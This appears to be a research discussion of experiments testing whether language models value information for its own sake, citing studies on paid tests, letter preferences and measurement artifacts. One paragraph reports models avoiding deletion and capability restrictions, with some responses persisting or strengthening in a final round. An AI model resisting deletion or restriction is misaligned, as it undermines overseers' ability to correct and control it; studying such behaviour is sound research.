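Some language models pay for useless information. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), seven models could pay for one of two tests before they acted. They chose 108 tests that were not worth the fee, including 61 that had no expected benefit. This resembles the behavior of the monkeys and mice that gave up water for information they could not use, but the models may also have misjudged what the tests were worth. To rule this out, an experimenter could tell a model that the result cannot affect its choice, and offer a second test that gives a random result for the same price. If the model bought both tests equally often, it would not be seeking information.

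*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) provides a good basis for such a test. It gives agents decisions in which a person holds some of the missing facts, and a solver calculates exactly how much each fact could change the best plan. It also includes control facts that don't change the plan. If an agent kept asking for these after learning they were irrelevant, and gave up reward to do so, thoroughness alone would be a less likely explanation.

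In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), models chose which letters to read. When choosing their preferred theme cost no coins, Claude Opus 4 chose it 42 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 55 per cent. Both still chose it about a quarter of the time when they could have earned more coins by choosing differently. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear what the coins meant to the models, and giving up coins is evidence of a preference only if the models valued them.

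*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) used a final round to test other preferences, such as an aversion to deletion. If a model avoids a restriction on its capabilities only because it will need them later, it should stop avoiding the restriction in the final round. GPT-5's response to this threat was statistically significant in ordinary rounds but not in the final one, which the researchers count as partial support for an instrumental explanation. But the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, so the response may hardly have changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses persisted in the final round, and the Claude models' grew stronger. Adapting this test to information would also require checking that the model expected no further rounds, since otherwise it would have a reason to keep learning.

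The third test resembles one in which psychologists make a food unappealing to a rat, for instance by pairing it with illness, and see whether the rat still presses the lever that delivers it. The experimenter could tell the software agent that the documentation belongs to another program. If the agent still opened it, the experimenter could move the file and offer a different source of the same facts. An agent with only a habit should have no particular interest in the new source.

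The results would also have to hold up when the experimenter changed the wording and format of the test. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) found that 87.6 per cent of the model-specific part of measured preferences shifted when only the measuring method changed. Two models with the same pretrained weights, differing only in later training, agreed less with each other than with unrelated models. If preferences about information behave the same way, experimenters should test a model before and after adding a novelty reward to its training. Otherwise they could mistake an interest the model already had for one the reward produced.
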